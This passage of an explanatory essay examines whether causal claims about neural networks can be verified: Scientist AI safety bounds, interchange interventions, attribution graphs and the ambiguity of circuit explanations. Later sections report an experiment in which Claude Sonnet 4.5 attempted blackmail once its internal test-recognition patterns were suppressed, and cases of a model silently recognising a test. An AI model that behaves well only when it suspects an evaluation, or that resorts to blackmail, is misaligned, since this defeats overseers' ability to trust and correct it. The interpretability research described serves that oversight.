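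The argument that the Predictor will not develop goals depends mainly on the training objective. The training loss reaches zero only when the network's answers equal the posterior, and nothing in training may reward a network for the consequences of its answers. In an influence diagram of the training, no chain would run from an answer through the world to the score. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

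P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised networks can be grouped by their training loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody can compute either directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers search for dangerous networks with similar losses, which could disprove that R is small but couldn't prove it.

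Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which requires the Predictor to misclassify all 10,000 turns as safe. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability is 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the illustration offers little reassurance, because networks generalise. A network that misclassifies flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the chance of that could be closer to 1%.

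The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly may therefore count as safe yet miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, and a better training objective would not fix this. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open, along with misuse, honest but uncoordinated mistakes and the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

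Fornasiere and colleagues want predictions to pass through an explicit causal model whose variables are named in ordinary language, so people can inspect the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might still contain beliefs that never appear in such explanations, and finding them would require inspecting the network itself.

### Learning causes without acting

Critics of Scientist AI object that it can't learn causes without acting. The Predictor runs no experiments, and its training excludes the feedback other systems use to learn the effects of their actions. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this objection for learning from observation alone.

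The training data would include other people's experiments, and the design adds causal assumptions, such as that effects don't precede their causes. Bengio and colleagues also allow later observations, including the results of using the system, into the dataset for a new training run. The Predictor can therefore learn from experiments, though the design doesn't let it run any. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data will eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all potentially observable facts could, but even those facts may be consistent with several models. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open problem to get accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a different prediction.

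When several models remain, the Predictor averages over them. Suppose the records of the vessel fit two explanations equally well. In one, the sensor only measures the pressure, so forcing the reading low leaves the rupture risk at 2%. In the other, a controller sets the pressure according to the reading, so forcing the reading low cuts the risk to 0.12%. If the Predictor assigns the two explanations equal probability, its estimate is 1.06%, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5% blocks the plan. The plan would pass only if the Predictor assigned the first explanation a probability below about 20%.

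Averaging can therefore make a guardrail cautious without any experiments, provided that the right explanation gets enough weight, but it is a poor way to find out which explanation is right. To test that, an engineer could vent the vessel to a harmless pressure, force the reading low for a moment, and see whether the controller responded. The Predictor's estimate would stay at 1.06% until someone ran that test and trained a new version on the result.

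## Can the causal workings of a trained network be verified?

People who want to check a network's causal knowledge directly have to examine its internal workings, because neither its own explanations nor a world model recovered from its choices shows what goes on inside it.

A trained network is in some ways an ideal subject for causal research because it is itself a structural causal model, and its structure is known. Each artificial neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier neurons, by a rule that the network's parameters specify. A researcher with access to the parameters can read every activation, set any of them to any value and run the same input again. The clinic's patient could receive only one of the treatments, but a researcher can run the same prompt through a network a thousand times and alter a different activation each time. The full model's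 size makes it hard to understand, so researchers look for a much smaller causal model that predicts what the full one does.

The causes inside a network are different from what the network has learned about causes in the world. Suppose a network forecasts storms from barometer readings. Altering the activations that represent the reading changes the forecast, so the reading is a cause of the forecast inside the network, although barometers don't cause storms. A researcher could trace this mechanism perfectly and still not know whether the network would advise someone to prevent a storm by pushing the needle. To learn that, the researcher would need to find the mechanism the network uses to answer questions about interventions, which may be a different one.

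### Swapping activations between runs

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the interchange intervention, the standard test of whether a small causal model describes a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers take a representation the network created for one input and swap it in while the network processes another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher proposes that it adds x and y first, stores the sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activations of those neurons, which should represent 9. The researcher then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, which normally gives 6, but replaces the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones. If the proposal is right, the network will now add 9 and 3 and output 12.

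An output of 12 isn't enough to confirm the proposal. Each number in the first run is 3 higher than its counterpart in the second, so copying any two of them raises the total by 6. Copying from a run on 4, 6, 9 instead gives a different total for each pair.

| What the neurons store | Output after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Output after copying from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
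| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The total | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the small model's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, uses this share to measure how closely the small model approximates the network. If the output matches the prediction for every possible swap, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

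For single digits, a computer could try every swap, since there are only 1,000 inputs and a million ways to pair them. That would be verification in the strict sense. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, so researchers can test only a tiny sample, which gives them evidence rather than proof.

A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one because the network may add the numbers in a different order, store x + y somewhere else, or spread it across neurons that do other work too. For example, one neuron might hold x + y + z and another x + y − z, so that x + y is half their sum. To handle sums that are spread out like this, researchers search for a mapping, a function that turns the activations into a new set of numbers, one or more of which might represent x + y. They swap those numbers and then convert the result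 back into activations.

### How much of a language model have researchers explained?

Anthropic's work on attribution graphs is the best-known attempt to trace causes inside a commercial language model. Single neurons in such models tend to have many unrelated roles, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's neuron layers. The substitute consists of millions of units called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They draw the result as a graph, remove the parts that matter least, and test what remains by altering features in the original model.

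Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

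This test resembles the addition test and is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, but it is looser. An ordinary interchange intervention copies activations that the network produced itself. Lindsey and colleagues often pushed features beyond their normal range, and some swaps needed a stronger push than others, so the resulting activations may have been ones that no real prompt would produce.

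Later work found similar results by other methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study of cities, states and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a set of internal patterns that each correspond to a word. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed all four of its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is stronger evidence than a single changed answer, because one internal variable had the right effect on four different calculations.

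How much of a model's behaviour this research explains depends on what is measured. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neuron layers of a small 18-layer model with the substitute and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports early results on 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly until the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm.

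| | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Prompts on which the substitute predicted the same next token | 50% |
| Arora and colleagues | Preference for the right verb that about 200 neurons reproduce | Nearly 100% |
| Anthropic | Accuracy despite the harmful statement, before and after suppressing one feature | 48% → 93% |

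The two high figures are for narrow behaviours that the researchers chose in advance, while the two low ones are for a wide range of prompts. Someone checking a general-purpose AI for dangerous behaviour must also cover a wide range of prompts, and does not know which behaviour to study.

Arora and colleagues' measure, faithfulness, is calculated as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

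where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. A circuit is a part of the network that is supposed to produce the behaviour. For m(circuit), the researchers replace the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average, and for m(nothing), they do this to all the neurons. If the three values were 4.8, 1 and 5, faithfulness would be 3.8/4, or 0.95. The attention layers, which move information between words, keep running throughout. The 200 neurons therefore account for what the neurons contribute, not for the whole computation.

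Anthropic's original graphs also left out how the model decides which words to attend to. A later article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread added this.

A graph small enough for people to read also explains less. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning roughly that features accounted for 87% of the influences that mattered. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. The graphs also describe the substitute model, not the original. Researchers add error terms to the substitute so that its output exactly matches the original's on the prompt they are studying, but the two models may still produce that output through different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably in later layers.

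### A flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm

When researchers search for a mapping, the mapping itself can perform the computation they attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, for example that each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart and can produce every possible output, given the right activations.

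Suppose a layer of the addition network has scrambled the three numbers beyond recognition without losing any information. A flexible mapping can unscramble them, add x and y, and label the result. When the researcher replaces 3 with 9, the mapping calculates that the output should be 12 and supplies whatever activations make the rest of the network output 12. The swap succeeds every time, although the network may never have computed x + y.

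Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. In their task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm matched untrained language models in 100% of swaps, even though their parameters were random and they couldn't do the task. It also matched trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

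The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, and most researchers allow only linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. In the same experiments, the success of linear mappings roughly tracked the model's performance during training, and their match was close to perfect only once training was complete. A flexible eight-layer mapping was almost perfect from the start.

But a linear mapping will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) acknowledges that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do this, but adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model. That is only moderately reassuring, since most researchers had searched with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues also found that these mappings sometimes scored higher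 than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear mappings can learn part of the task.

Another remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences containing familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the mappings' training data. This failure is expected if a mapping has only learned to steer the network towards the right names, but not if it has found a real variable. Researchers can also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the mapping does equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned.

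Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Some researchers studying how to read information out of networks had earlier proposed measuring the mapping's description length. A mapping that performs the addition itself would then have a longer description than one that only points to the sum. This seems sensible, but someone must still decide how many extra bits a more accurate match is worth.

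### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will pass. Suppose a layer of the addition network stores x, y and z in three separate neurons, and the next layer adds them all at once, in no order. A rotation turns the first two neurons into one number proportional to x + y and another proportional to x − y. Swapping only the first of these numbers always gives the output expected if the network added x and y first. Other rotations work equally well for y + z and x + z, so three incompatible accounts of the order of the steps pass every swap.

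Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many different explanations fit the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed different combinations of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, such as "and" and "or".

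They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to search for parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These were toy networks, and a network that does more may have fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. A language model has to use its neurons for a vast number of tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears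 in large models should show why.

Some of these explanations may be true at the same time. A network could compute the same thing in two separate places, and each place would then be a perfect circuit. An engineer who finds and disables one circuit for a dangerous behaviour may therefore leave the other intact.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. Any of the three accounts of the addition network will do for someone who only wants to predict its output after a swap. But two explanations can agree in every test so far and disagree about a new situation. Suppose one explanation of a network that controls the factory's pressure vessel is that it estimates the pressure from the sensor alone, and another is that it also uses the temperature. In ordinary operation, the sensor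 reading and the temperature rise and fall together, so both explanations predict the same actions, but they predict different actions if the sensor jams. It is then useful to test interventions on which the explanations disagree, until those that remain agree about every situation that matters.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many disputes about the inner workings of networks come from confusing the levels of Pearl's ladder. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

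| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in one layer predict whether the model will refuse | People can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model uses this information |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The activations affect refusal on the prompts tested | Whether other parts do so too, and what happens with new kinds of attack |
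| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model obeyed, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have prevented this failure | Whether it would prevent others |

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. For instance, papers used words such as "encodes", or called a circuit "the" circuit for a behaviour, when their experiments showed only that changing the relevant part of the network had some effect. The count depends on how one reads such words, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show that half of the findings were wrong.

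Claims about safety are often counterfactual, for example that harm would have occurred without a safeguard, or that a model would have behaved worse if it had not recognised a test. The Decoder describes an experiment on the second kind of claim with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a staged scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. When the researchers suppressed internal patterns related to words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in some runs.

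Average effects don't show how a change affects individual cases. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests, and a change to its activations raises this to 70. The change may have turned 30 failures into refusals and left the other responses as they were. Or it may have turned all 60 failures into refusals while making the model comply with 30 requests it used to refuse. Randomised trials of medical treatments have the same limitation.

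With a network, however, researchers can run each of the 100 requests with and without the altered activations and see which answers change. If they reuse the random numbers for choosing each token, only the altered activations and their effects differ between the two runs. For questions about particular activations, it therefore seems too pessimistic to consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data, as Joshi and colleagues do.

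Causal claims are harder to verify when they are about a concept. To find out what a model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test, researchers have to know which activations represent the suspicion and whether they represent anything else. If the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" also help the model recognise wrongdoing, suppressing them could lead to blackmail by weakening that recognition rather than by removing the suspicion. Rerunning the model with those patterns suppressed would still correctly show the effect of changing the activations, but not the effect of removing the suspicion. The finding would be more convincing if suppressing the same patterns didn't change the model's behaviour when it had no reason to suspect a test.

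Claims that something is absent are harder still to verify. Explaining some of a model's behaviour doesn't show that it has no hidden goal, because the goal might be in the part nobody has explained. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method would very likely miss important computations, so failing to find a problem is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand how networks work, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This research includes investigating why models misbehaved in particular incidents and monitoring their activations for problems that don't appear in what they write. One reason for the urgency is that newer models can solve more problems without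 writing out their reasoning. Finding the cause of one known action is a much smaller task than ruling out every dangerous mechanism in advance.

### Are built-in variables easier to check?

Designers could make a network easier to inspect from the start. The architecture in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) encourages the network to use few neurons at a time. For one prompt, a circuit of 11 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and for 14 of 15 others, 50 neurons or fewer were enough. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in an ordinary model, but their circuit had to work for many sentences, while each of these had to work for only one. A fair comparison would use the same prompts on two networks of similar ability.

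Even with small circuits, people have to work out what each neuron means. A network with built-in causal variables seems to avoid this problem. Suppose the clinic's network has a unit labelled "severity", and the network's recommendation depends on the patient's condition only through that unit. Nobody has to search for a mapping, so the objection that a flexible mapping can fit anything no longer applies. The investigator can set the unit to "mild" and see whether the recommendation changes as it should.

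The label may be wrong, though. If all the severe patients in the training data were old, the unit may have learned to respond to age. Swapping activations among those patients wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the old patients and the severe patients are the same people. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about a language model's variables for tone and topic when the two always change together in the training data. To tell age from severity, the investigator needs some patients who are young and severe, or old and mild. Causal representation learning needs varied data for the same reason, so building the variable into the network doesn't remove the requirement.

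Plain-English labels don't solve the problem either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions became more informative with training and helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training rewarded accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which ordinary words have unusual meanings, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods.

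A correctly labelled unit may also carry extra information. Suppose the severity unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and severe patients score about 0.9. The network could use 0.91 for severe patients from one hospital and 0.94 for those from another, and later layers could learn to treat the two groups differently. The graph would show that the recommendation depends only on severity, but the network would also be using the hospital. An interchange intervention can detect this. The investigator copies the unit's value from one severe patient to another from a different hospital. If the graph is right, the recommendation should stay exactly the same.
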